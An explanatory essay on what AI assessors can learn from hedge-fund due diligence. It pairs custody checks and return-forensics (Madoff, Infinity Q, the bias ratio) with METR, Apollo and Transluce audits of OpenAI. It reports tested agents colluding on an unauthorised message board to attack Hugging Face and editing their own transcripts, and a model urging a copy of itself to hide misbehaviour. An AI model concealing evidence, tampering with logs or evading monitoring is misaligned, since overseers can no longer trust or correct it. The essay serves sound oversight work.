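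METR removed the checklist's specific language and some other details from the public version of its evaluation. Lucas Sato of METR wrote on the online forum LessWrong that none of the redactions affected its conclusions. But wording matters in a questionnaire, because a developer could truthfully deny having trained a model "to hide its reasoning" if it had only penalised the model for reasoning that looked bad, which might have the same effect. A reader who can't see the exact questions and answers has to trust that METR closed such gaps, much as an investor in a feeder fund has to trust the feeder's checks.

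In its next evaluation of an OpenAI model, in November 2025, METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on GPT-5. It cited no risk-critical changes in the model's architecture, in what training rewarded, or in what the model had the means to do. An outsider can't determine the first two from a model's replies, so METR presumably relied on OpenAI for them. Its conclusion from the test results therefore depended on OpenAI having described the model correctly.

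Some of a developer's answers are easier to check. When METR (2026) evaluated a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report. It also told METR about incidents inside the company, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. These reports were consistent with METR's own tests, which detected more cheating than in any other public model METR had run with the same software.

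METR found OpenAI's disclosures reassuring because it thought a company able to catch and report this behaviour would probably also catch something worse. Companies have little reason to invent embarrassing incidents, so an admission is usually more credible than a reassurance. But it doesn't show that the company has admitted everything. The 28 funds that disclosed one legal problem and left out others would have looked candid to anyone who didn't check further. METR also warned that future models might show fewer problems only because they had learned to evade monitoring, and that nobody could rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

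For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, e-mailed a 35-question survey to nine developers in April 2026. The questions covered protection for whistleblowers, outside testing, the use of models inside the company, and safety practices. Many were multiple choice, with room for comments. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered the survey for the previous edition.

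The four companies that didn't answer received the four lowest overall scores. This is weak evidence that silence indicates poor safety, because the graders used the survey answers and counted whether a company had responded. Z.ai answered and still finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud. Among the hedge funds, those with past legal trouble refused to answer about as often (15 percent) as those without (13 percent). A manager who turns away an allocator's investigators may also lose an investment, whereas the institute can only give a company a grade.

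The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that it could not independently verify companies' claims and had to assume that their official reports were truthful. Yet outsiders can check some of the answers. OpenAI told the institute that METR had not directly evaluated GPT-5.5. METR's public list of evaluations is consistent with this, since it includes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI's explanation was that METR had limited capacity and was already busy with a longer project. The list doesn't show whether this is true, but METR could confirm it. The institute could send the same questions to each company and to every testing organisation the company names.

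The questions about whistleblowers are harder to settle this way because most of them concern written policy, and a company can describe its policy accurately without revealing what happens to people who use it. In the index, for example, Meta's policy scored reasonably well on quality, but the institute concluded that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a promise not to criticise the company) and suppressing dissent in other ways. An evaluator would need to ask former employees how whistleblowers are treated in practice, just as a fund investigator would ask the manager about the rule and the bank about the practice.

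### What employees say in private

An embedded assessor, who works inside a developer's offices and systems under agreed terms, can question the people who did the work. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes assessments that would give outsiders access to a developer's staff, systems and documents. With that access, an assessor could ask an engineer how often an alarm went off and then check the log. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising the work around a developer's safety claims, which assessors would try to verify or falsify. This is close to the fund investigator's method, except that the answers and the records both come from the developer.

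Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published on 16 November, that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published the same day, lists "Employee discussions and attestation" among the protocols. According to Apollo's account, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may publish information that rests on discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

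If an engineer tells Apollo that her team stopped a safety test early because the first results looked bad, Apollo can look for the test's records. It can report the finding from those records if they support her account, although OpenAI may still ask it to redact confidential details. If the records don't exist or Apollo can't access them, it can ask OpenAI to confirm her account, but has to leave it out if OpenAI declines.

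The rule protects OpenAI from having a mistaken or speculative remark published as fact. This concern is reasonable, since a fifth of fund managers misstated facts about their own funds in interviews, and an engineer may know only part of a large project. Attestation also turns a casual remark into a formal statement that the company must stand behind, as a signature does for a manager's "no". Employees may talk more freely if they know that Apollo can't publish their remarks without attestation. Apollo can still use those remarks as leads, which is much of the value of an open conversation.

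The rule suppresses testimony that only the company can confirm. This could include accounts of pressure to finish a test quickly, or of a warning that a manager gave only in a meeting. When an employee contradicts the company's official answer, she is the second source, and the rule lets the company decide whether the public hears from her. OpenAI also has the most reason to withhold attestation when the information is most damaging. Apollo's right to report a refusal helps, but how much it helps depends on how much detail Apollo may give. "OpenAI declined to attest to one statement" might refer to a trade secret or to a serious failure.

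Other restrictions make it harder to collect leads in the first place. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can freely hold substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before continuing the conversation, so an employee with a complaint about the company would have to make it with the company's knowledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" and that no assessor had access to Slack, where staff message one another. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and have a process for getting statements from the company about what they learn informally.

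Whether employees speak up also depends on what they think will happen to them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the company's oversight bodies that its handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have a personal stake in the dispute, but if they are even partly right, Apollo could conclude little from a lack of employee complaints.

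A better rule would still bar Apollo from publishing uncorroborated remarks as fact, but would count agreement between employees it interviewed separately as corroboration. It would also let Apollo state the subject of any statement that OpenAI declined to confirm. OpenAI could still publicly dispute the employees' account, but could no longer keep it private by staying silent.

### Which answers have a second source

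Interviews and questionnaires transfer to AI developers in part. They work on funds when someone other than the manager knows the answer and is free to give it. Typical questions to a developer differ greatly in this respect:

| Question to the developer | Who or what else could supply the answer | Can an assessor compare the answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Which organisations tested the model before release? | Those organisations | Yes |
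| What could the testers examine and publish? | The testers and their contracts | Yes, if the contracts allow it |
| Has anyone sued the company over its models? | Courts and claimants | Yes |
| Do employment agreements restrict talk about safety? | Former employees who signed them | Yes, if they are willing to talk |
| Does the model cheat on tests? | The assessor's own tests | Partly, since the model may behave differently elsewhere |
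| Has the company caught the model misbehaving in internal use? | Staff and monitoring logs | Only from inside the company |
| Did training discourage the model from revealing its intentions? | Staff, training code and training records | Only from inside the company |
| Did the company leave bad results out of the system card? | Staff and test records | Only from inside the company |
| Would the company delay a profitable launch over a bad result? | Nobody, until it happens | No |
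| Does the model have a dangerous ability that no test has revealed? | Possibly nobody | No |

The questions whose answers can be checked with outside sources mostly concern the company's dealings with other people. They are still worth asking, because a developer that misdescribes its outside testing gives an assessor good reason to doubt its other answers. The OpenAI pilot has already produced a disagreement about outside testing. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". According to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026), OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. The written agreement and the requests each side made under it would help to show who is right. Transluce, another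 assessor, has planned for such disputes. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises a public account of which access requests OpenAI approved and which it declined.

Most questions that bear directly on a model's safety can't be answered from an outside source. A fund can't buy a share or move cash without dealing with another institution, but a developer can train a model, test it and use it internally without leaving a record anywhere else. An embedded assessor can compare what staff say with internal logs and code. Those records are better evidence than an answer written for the assessor, because staff usually made them for their own use before anyone asked. But the company still chooses which ones to hand over, and the SEC's examiners learned little from depository records they had obtained through Madoff.

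Assessors should still ask questions whose answers they can't yet check, word them precisely in writing, and have a named executive sign the answers. Evidence may emerge later, when an employee leaves, a court orders the company to produce documents, or an accident leads to an investigation. Assessors could then compare it with the answers signed before the launch to see whether the company had told the truth.

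## Records held by someone other than the firm being checked

A signed answer becomes useful when an assessor has a record to compare it with. Allocators can get one without a lawsuit or a leak, because other firms record information about a fund as part of their daily work. Custody is independent when the manager doesn't own the custodian and the custodian will answer investors' questions directly. Administration is independent when the administrator builds the fund's books from data that banks and brokers send it. Pricing is independent when someone other than the manager chooses both the method and the numbers that go into it. Hiring a famous firm for any of these jobs is weak evidence of independence, because the manager can still control the information that firm works from.

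### Checking a fund's records

An allocator begins by asking the custodian for a list of everything it holds for the fund on a particular date. The allocator should look up the custodian's contact details itself, because a dishonest manager could supply an accomplice's telephone number. It should also choose the date without warning the manager and avoid quarter-ends, when Madoff claimed to have moved his clients out of shares. Even the specialist investigators in Brown and colleagues' study could not verify the assets of 8 percent of funds.

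The allocator then compares the list with the manager's trading records and the administrator's accounts. Suppose a fund reports a value of $50 million, and the three sets of books look like this:

| Holding | Manager | Administrator | Custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in company A, at $50 each | 400,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Shares in company B, at $40 each | 250,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
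| Bonds of company C, at face value | $12 million | $12 million | None |
| Cash | $8 million | $8 million | $8 million |

The missing bonds make up 24 percent of the fund. The manager may say that he has just bought them and the seller has not delivered them yet, but then the fund would not have paid for them either, and the custodian would hold $20 million in cash instead of $8 million. If he says that a lender has the bonds as collateral, the allocator can write to the lender. If no lender has them, the allocator should ask the custodian who received the $12 million. Buyers normally pay for securities at the moment they receive them, so a payment that brought no bonds into the account needs a very good explanation.

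If the administrator copied the bond purchase from a file the manager sent, their two sets of books agree but have only one source. An allocator would be careless to side with them just because they outnumber the third set.

The allocator tests what the manager and the bank have said about who can move cash by tracing a recent transfer to see who entered it, who approved it and whether the administrator could have stopped it. Some reviewers also ask an employee to try sending a small payment alone, which the bank's system should refuse.

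To check pricing, the allocator asks the administrator how much of the fund's value comes from exchange prices, dealers' quotes and the manager's own estimates. A manager who overstates everything he prices himself by 20 percent inflates the fund's reported value by 1 percent if those holdings make up 5 percent of the fund, and by 12 percent if they make up 60 percent. The allocator can also compare past sale prices with the valuations just before the sales. A fund that valued a bond at $90 and sold it a week later for $60 has probably mispriced other bonds too.

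Finally, the allocator looks up the auditor in a public register, calls it and asks whether it signed the opinion on the fund's accounts. Bayou, a Connecticut hedge fund firm that collapsed in 2005, sent investors audits from an accounting firm that its own finance chief had set up, so the question is reasonable even if it sounds insulting. Many auditors refuse to answer, so an allocator may have to make their cooperation a condition of investing.

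### What the SEC changed after Madoff

The SEC adopted changes to its custody rule in December 2009 (Federal Register, 2010). The old rule already required investment advisers, in most cases, to keep clients' assets with a "qualified custodian". Registered brokers qualified, so a manager who owned a brokerage, as Madoff did, could be his own custodian. An adviser could also send clients their account statements itself, as long as an accountant verified the assets in a surprise visit once a year.

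The new rule ended that choice by requiring custodians to send statements directly to clients. The adviser must make a real effort to find out whether they do, for example by getting copies. Checking that the statements are available on the custodian's website isn't enough. An adviser that also sends its own statements must urge clients to compare the two.

Most advisers with control over client assets must also have an annual surprise examination by an accountant, who chooses the time. An accountant who finds a material discrepancy has one business day to tell the SEC. An accountant who resigns or is dismissed has four business days to report the departure and explain any dispute over the scope of the work that contributed to it. This makes it harder for an adviser to get rid of an inquisitive accountant quietly.

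The SEC lets an adviser or its affiliate hold clients' assets, but the adviser then needs a report on its internal controls as well as the surprise examination. Both must come from an accounting firm that is registered with and regularly inspected by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator.

The proposal drew more than 1,300 letters, about 1,100 of them form letters or close copies from smaller advisory firms. Many critics argued that a surprise examination adds little when an independent custodian already sends statements to clients. The SEC replied that it had recently brought cases alleging that advisers stole assets held by independent custodians. An adviser with authority over an account can tell the custodian to pay money out. The custodian's statement will accurately show the payment, but that protects only clients who read it. The SEC did agree that the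 examination was not worth its cost for advisers whose only power over an account was to deduct their fees.

A hedge fund needs no surprise examination if it sends investors audited accounts within 120 days of the end of its financial year and the same regulator inspects its auditor. The SEC reasoned that auditors also verify that assets exist, test their valuations and check a selection of transactions that the manager can't predict. But the custodian then doesn't have to send statements to the fund's investors. The SEC acknowledged that these investors don't regularly receive reports that someone is holding the assets properly, and told its staff to look for a remedy. So an allocator still has to ask the custodian directly.

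### Infinity Q and the outside pricing service

Infinity Q Capital Management ran a mutual fund and a hedge fund that together reported about $3 billion in assets. Both funds held private contracts with banks, and the payouts depended on how much the prices of other assets moved. No exchange quotes prices for such contracts, so Infinity Q told investors that an independent service owned by Bloomberg calculated the contracts' value from their terms.

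The firm's founder, James Velissaris, entered false information into the service and secretly altered its code so that it ignored some of the contracts' terms. The service then reported inflated values under Bloomberg's name. The Justice Department's *Founder And Former Chief Investment Officer Of Infinity Q Sentenced To 15* reports that, as a result, identical contracts had very different values in the two funds and some contracts had mathematically impossible values.

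Suppose a contract pays the fund $100,000 for each percentage point by which a share index's volatility finishes below 20 percent. Volatility measures the size of price swings and can't be less than zero, so the contract can never pay more than $2 million. A reported value of $2.5 million would require volatility of minus 5 percent. Anyone with the true terms could see that the value was impossible without knowing why Velissaris had bought the contract.

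The auditor chose some of the contracts itself and calculated their values independently, but it got the terms from Velissaris, who had altered the banks' documents to match his false entries. Its figures were close to his, and it approved them. The SEC had counted on auditors' unpredictable choices to protect fund investors, but Velissaris could wait for the auditor to choose and then forge the documents. The banks on the other side of the contracts knew the real terms, so asking them directly would have exposed him.

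SEC (2022) alleged that the overvaluation exceeded $1 billion, and that at times during the pandemic the funds were worth half of what investors were told. When the SEC began asking questions in 2020, Velissaris altered documents before handing them over, removing a promise that both funds would use the same price for the same holding. He also invented minutes for valuation committee meetings. In February 2021, SEC staff confronted the firm with information that he had been adjusting the pricing model, and it removed him. He later pleaded guilty. Bloomberg Law's *Infinity Q Founder to Pay CFTC $2 Million Without Restitution* (2026) reported that he was serving 15 years in prison and that a judge had ordered him to pay a further $2.2 million penalty.

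An AI assessor can easily end up in the position of an auditor whose independent calculation relies on an input from the company. The assessor may choose its own questions and score the answers itself, but still be testing a version of the model that the developer specially prepared.

### Car loans with more than one claim on them

A custodian can confirm that an asset exists without knowing whether the owner has promised it to someone else. Suppose a finance company owns $100 million in car loans. It borrows $80 million from each of two banks and pledges all of the car loans to both. Either bank can call the car buyers and confirm that they exist and are paying. But the banks would have to compare lists to discover that they have lent $160 million against $100 million of collateral.

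US authorities allege that something similar happened at Tricolor, a Texas company that lent to car buyers with poor credit. The SEC (2026) sued three former executives on 18 August, alleging that they pledged hundreds of millions of dollars in car loans to more than one set of investors. Romero (2026), in *SEC accuses Tricolor executives of hiding $800 million collateral hole*, reports that they are also accused of putting dead loans into the pools that backed the company's bonds.

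The former chief financial officer and a former finance executive pleaded guilty to fraud in December 2025 and are cooperating with prosecutors, according to the Justice Department (2025). The former chief operating officer has also pleaded guilty, according to Law360's *Tricolor's Ex-COO Cops To Fraud Charges Tied To Collapse*. The founder and former chief executive, Daniel Chu, is contesting the charges, and his lawyer has called him innocent. Investment Executive's *SEC charges trio of Tricolor execs* (2026) noted in August that the case against him was unproven. A judge refused to dismiss the lead criminal charge, according to Law360's *Tricolor Founder Can't Ax 'Infrequently Charged' Lead Count*. National Law Review (2026) reported that the trial was set for 19 October, or 1 February 2027 if the defence won more time.

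A developer could use one safety test in much the same way. It might have an assessor test one version of a model in March, change the model in April and June, and cite the March test for all three versions. Each customer who checked would learn that the test took place. To see the problem, they would need a list of which version each test covered, kept by someone other than the company's marketing department.

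### Who could be custodian for a model

Developers normally keep their own weights, logs and test transcripts. An outside body could store a copy of the weights to preserve that version for later study, but the developer could still use a different one. The owner of a share can't keep a spare, because the share is an entry in a central register, but anyone who has a model's file can copy it perfectly.

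A custodian for AI would therefore have to answer different questions from a fund's custodian. An assessor wants to know whether customers are using the model it tested, whether the company trained other models without mentioning them, and whether anyone has changed the logs.

Cloud providers' records could help reveal undisclosed training. Many developers rent computing power, and the provider has to keep records of how many chips they used and for how long. Suppose a provider billed a developer for 100 million chip-hours in a year, and the developer's own records show 60 million for training, 20 million for serving customers and 8 million for testing, leaving 12 million unexplained. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, the missing hours amount to about 1.7 × 10^25 calculations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk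 if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, so the missing hours would be enough to train such a model.

An assessor could not tell from the bill what the developer did with those hours, which might have gone to failed experiments. Providers aren't always independent of developers. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Google trains its own models in its own data centres, which makes it its own custodian. A developer might also use several providers, so an assessor would need all the bills, just as the two banks would need each other's lists.

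Secure computing environments could let an assessor test a model without being able to copy its weights. The developer would load the model and the assessor would load its questions onto a machine that neither side fully controlled, and the machine would release only the agreed results. This would also keep the questions from the developer, which could otherwise train the model to answer them. Some processors already on sale, including some of Nvidia's AI chips, keep data encrypted while they work on it. But someone would still have to confirm that the developer loaded the right model.

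**Hardware attestation** addresses that problem. A chip can calculate a short fingerprint, called a hash, of the model weights it has loaded and sign it with a secret key built into the hardware. Changing even one number in the weights produces a different fingerprint. If the fingerprint from the assessor's test matches the one from the machines serving customers, the assessor tested the same weights that customers use. Customers also use the hidden instructions and filters around the weights, so the check would have to cover those too. It also depends on the chip's key staying secret, and a developer that owns its data centre has the physical access that would help someone extract it.

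**Tamper-evident logs** use the same kind of fingerprint. The computer calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so each one depends on the whole log up to that point. Every evening the company sends the latest fingerprint, which reveals nothing about the log's contents, to an outsider. If someone later changes an old entry, its fingerprint and all later ones change, and the log no longer matches the fingerprints the outsider received. Web browsers already rely on public logs built in a similar way to detect fraudulent website certificates.

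Such a log can show that nobody has changed an entry since the company sent the fingerprint, but not that the entry was true when written or that the company logged everything. If Velissaris had kept his false contract terms in a tamper-evident log, the log would have preserved them without revealing that they were false.

### What each level of audit can rule out

The main parts of this technology exist, but assessors do not yet have a routine way to use them together at a leading developer. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues set out four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify and what access it needs:

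| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks; black-box access to several versions, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment; undisclosed models | Possible, with early pilots complete |
| 2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | Careless practice; selective reporting of test results | Sophisticated fraud; undisclosed training | Expected by the middle of 2026 |
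| 3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, power to examine anything relevant | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| 4, very high | Continuous; full access, unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware itself | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating; hardware compromised before delivery | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

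They recommended the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They called the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible at the time of writing. They roughly estimated that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and that the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year.

At the first level, auditors mostly take what the company tells them at face value. At the second, they gather direct evidence but assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Protection against active deception therefore begins at the third level, which, like the fourth, was not yet practical. An allocator can get some of that protection by writing to a custodian, which already keeps the record for its own reasons. But an AI auditor has to build the monitoring that would produce such a record, and needs the company's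 permission to install it.

At the fourth level, several teams with no shared dependencies would examine the same company, so a developer could not succeed by misleading or winning over just one of them. Infinity Q's investors had a pricing service and an auditor, but both relied on information from Velissaris.

### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them had been using a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (2026), published on 26 August, describes outsiders' attempt to establish what had happened. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation,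 spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

OpenAI supplied nearly all the investigators' evidence. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search the company's systems themselves.

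METR also could not query the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it meant METR could not rerun the test with different instructions to see what caused the behaviour.

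OpenAI also set the dates under review, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR wrote that the removals did not matter to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise in the report.

METR had planned one two-day visit. For its first two visits, it worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of a break-in. A search like that can easily miss agents that helped with the planning but never attacked anything. METR asked how OpenAI had put the data together and reported the gaps, and OpenAI invited it back twice. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had touched the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. METR said both return visits substantially deepened its understanding. An assessor who accepted the first set would have missed most of the agents without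 knowing it.

METR checked whether the final set was complete with a test much like a fund reconciliation. It picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had small gaps, it estimated that it had a little over 90 percent of what the agents did there.

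A random sample of 100 messages can easily miss a small omission, though it will probably reveal a large one. If one message in 500 came from an agent whose transcript was missing, there would be about an 82 percent chance that the sample included none of those messages (0.998^100). A fund missing 0.2 percent of its assets has a small problem, but a single missing transcript could contain the most serious act in the incident.

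The message board and the transcripts came from different computer systems, so accidentally leaving out a transcript would leave messages on the board that no transcript accounted for. This makes the comparison good evidence against carelessness. It is much weaker evidence against fraud, because OpenAI controlled both systems, and a company in its position could hide an agent by removing it from both. METR found no sign of this, and OpenAI stated that the transcripts were unredacted.

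METR did have one outside record, Hugging Face's report that it had cut off the agents' access on 13 July, which matched the transcripts. A victim's logs resemble a custodian's statement because another company writes them for its own purposes. If METR had obtained Hugging Face's full logs, it could have checked each attack in the transcripts against them and looked for attacks missing from the transcripts. This check works only when a model affects someone outside the developer, which most internal testing never does.

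The evidence was also weaker because agents had altered small parts of some of the transcripts. Fund records don't have this weakness, since the assets listed in a custodian's statement can't edit it, but an AI agent may be able to reach the computer that records its behaviour. An outside copy of the log, updated as the agent works, would protect against later changes but not against false information recorded in the first place.

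The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the analysis, and estimates that it used about $400,000 of free computing credit from the company. The same model accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model made mistakes and sometimes judged the agents too charitably, and could not rule out that it had been deceptive. A second analysis with another developer's model would have given METR a comparison, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read its transcripts.

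So far, only a small part of outside record-keeping carries over from funds to AI developers. It works on funds when an outsider holds the records and gets the information without going through the manager. Cloud bills, the logs of companies that a model attacks, and an assessor's own test transcripts can meet that condition, but training records, internal test results and model weights usually don't.

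Developers could change some of this with little effort. A company could send a daily fingerprint of its logs to an outside body and publish a fingerprint of the weights that each safety test covered. Neither step would reveal a trade secret, and both would commit the company to its records before it knew which ones an investigator would request.

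## Statistical tests on reported returns

An allocator needs a custodian's cooperation to check that a bond exists, but can test a fund's monthly returns without asking anyone. Many managers send their returns to commercial databases to attract investors, and ten years of reporting yields 120 numbers. Returns-based forensics is the practice of checking those numbers alone for signs of manipulation.

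The tests compare a fund's record with patterns that real returns usually follow. If a fund's assets trade every day, one month's return is a poor predictor of the next. Small losses are not much rarer than small gains. A fund that owns shares tends to rise and fall with share prices. A manager who hides losses or invents returns usually breaks at least one of these patterns.

### Spreading a loss over several months

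The standard model of smoothing comes from Mila Getmansky, Andrew Lo and Igor Makarov's *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge Fund Returns* (2004). In this model, the return a fund reports for a month is a weighted average of its true returns for that month and earlier months:

reported return = w₀ × this month's true return + w₁ × last month's + w₂ × the month before that

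The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Suppose they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that a fund truly loses 10 percent in March and breaks even in every other month. It will report losses of 5 percent in March, 3 percent in April and 2 percent in May. Apart from compounding, the fund eventually reports the whole loss, so its average return doesn't change, but its worst month looks half as bad as it was.

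Analysts measure a fund's volatility by the standard deviation of its returns, which is roughly their typical distance from the average. If true returns are independent from month to month, smoothing multiplies their variance (the square of volatility) by the sum of the squared weights (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38). The volatility of the reported returns is therefore only about 62 percent of the true volatility, since the square root of 0.38 is about 0.62.

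Many investors compare funds by the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above the interest on cash by the volatility. Smoothing lowers the reported volatility without changing the average, so the ratio rises by a factor of 1/0.62, or about 1.6. A fund that earns 0.8 percent a month above cash with a true monthly volatility of 3 percent has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.92. After smoothing it would show 1.50, and could attract money from a better fund whose manager reported honestly.

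Smoothing can also be detected, because consecutive reported returns share some of the same true returns. First-order autocorrelation is the correlation between each month's return and the previous month's. For these weights it is (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2) / 0.38, or about 0.55, even if the true returns have none. Five years of uncorrelated monthly returns would typically give a figure within about 0.13 of zero, so an analyst would easily notice 0.55.

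Working out why the returns are smooth is harder. A fund may own bonds that last traded two months ago, and an honest manager has to value them partly from old prices, which produces the same pattern as deliberate smoothing. *The Bias Ratio As A Hedge Fund Fraud Indicator* (van Dyk, van Vuuren and Heymans, 2014) cites an estimate that managers' discretion accounts for 24 percent of the autocorrelation in hedge fund returns and the underlying assets for the other 76 percent.

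A manager can also smooth returns without using false prices. The Hedge Fund Journal's *Return Smoothing Practices* (2007), written by the software company Riskdata, describes a manager who asks several brokers to price the same asset and gets quotes 10 percent apart. He uses the lower quotes after a good month and the higher ones after a bad month. In the example, this raises the fund's Sharpe ratio from 2 to 4 and eliminates its losing months, which had been a fifth of the total. An auditor who checked the prices would find that a broker had quoted each one.

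Examining gains and losses separately can help distinguish old prices from manipulation. Old prices should delay reported gains and losses equally, but a manager trying to attract money would rather report gains at once and spread out the losses. Vanderbilt University's *Five cheats for catching hedge fund cheaters* (2010) lists this uneven delay among five warning signs studied by Nicolas Bollen, a finance professor there.

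Smooth returns have sometimes given investors years of warning. In 2009 an industry newsletter described the returns of AIJ Investment Advisors, a Japanese firm, as "unnaturally stable". AIJ claimed to have made 241 percent for its investors since 2002. By February 2012 some people were calling the firm "the Japanese Bernard Madoff", according to Vanderbilt University's *do not ignore signs of hedge fund fraud* (2012).

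### Counting small gains and small losses

A manager with some freedom over prices has most reason to use it when the fund is about to report a small loss, because a tiny adjustment turns a losing month into a winning one. Adil Abdulali, a risk manager at the fund of funds Protégé Partners, designed the bias ratio to detect this. It compares the number of returns just above zero with the number just below:

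bias ratio = (number of returns from 0 to +σ) / (1 + number of returns from −σ up to, but not including, 0)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the fund's own returns. The 1 prevents division by zero when a fund has no small losses. In this invented year, a manager reports three small losses as gains of 0.1 percent:

| Return (%) | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
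|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2.1 | −0.4 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 1.4 | −1.8 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 1.1 | −2.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Reported | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.4 | −1.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 | −3.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The standard deviation of the true returns is about 1.3 percent. Five returns fall between 0 and 1.3 percent and three between −1.3 percent and 0, so the bias ratio is 5/(1 + 3), or 1.25. By August the manager has overstated the fund's value by 1.2 percent, and he corrects this in October, when investors will see a bad month anyway. The standard deviation of the reported returns is about 1.5 percent. Nine of them fall between 0 and 1.5 percent and none between −1.5 percent and 0, so the bias ratio is 9.

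The reported returns are more volatile than the true ones, so an investor looking for suspiciously low volatility would find nothing wrong. But twelve months is too short for a reliable result. If the manager had left one of the small losses unchanged, the ratio would have been 4.

Riskdata, which sells software that calculates the ratio, applied it to known frauds after Madoff's arrest. *The Madoff Case* (Douady, Abdulali and Adlerberg, 2009) reported that most equity hedge funds scored between 1 and 3. Madoff's feeder fund Fairfield Sentry had scored between 6 and 7 since August 2005. Bayou, whose finance chief had founded its auditing firm, scored 6. Beacon Hill, whose fraud in mortgage-backed securities came to light in 2002, scored 7.

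Only 20 of the 2,281 equity funds in the comparison looked suspicious, and 6 of those were Madoff's fund and its feeders. Catching the same six by their high Sharpe ratios would have meant flagging 78 of 1,952 funds. The result is good but less impressive than it sounds, because the six funds reported nearly the same returns, so the test caught only one fraud. Douady and his co-authors did not establish whether the other 14 funds had done anything wrong, and they had a commercial interest in the answer.

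Beacon Hill's bias ratio of 7 is even weaker evidence because it was compared with the ratios of equity funds. In Riskdata's earlier study of 1,011 funds and indexes, 30 percent of funds with very illiquid assets had ratios above 15, so Beacon Hill would not have stood out among them. Riskdata took the cluster above 15 as proof of manipulation, but some strategies produce high ratios without manipulation. For example, a fund that holds only Treasury bills has a high ratio because it almost never has a losing month. An allocator should therefore compare a fund only with others that own similar assets.

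### The break at zero

Bollen and Pool (2009), in *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?*, looked for the same behaviour across a whole database by comparing the distribution of pooled monthly returns from 1994 to 2005 with a smooth curve. Small gains far outnumbered small losses, with a sharp break at zero. Naked Capitalism's *More Evidence of Hedge Funds Misreporting Results* quotes a report that up to 10 percent of the returns were distorted. InvestmentNews' *Hedge fund fudging scrutinized* applied the 10 percent to firms, but Bollen and Pool's estimate of more than 20,000 cases makes sense only for monthly returns.

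These small adjustments can cost investors money. Someone who joins a fund when its assets are overvalued pays too much, and the existing investors benefit. *Hedge Fund Return Misreporting* (Jylhä, 2011) cites Bollen and Pool's estimate that this transfer totaled $1 billion to $2 billion over the period.

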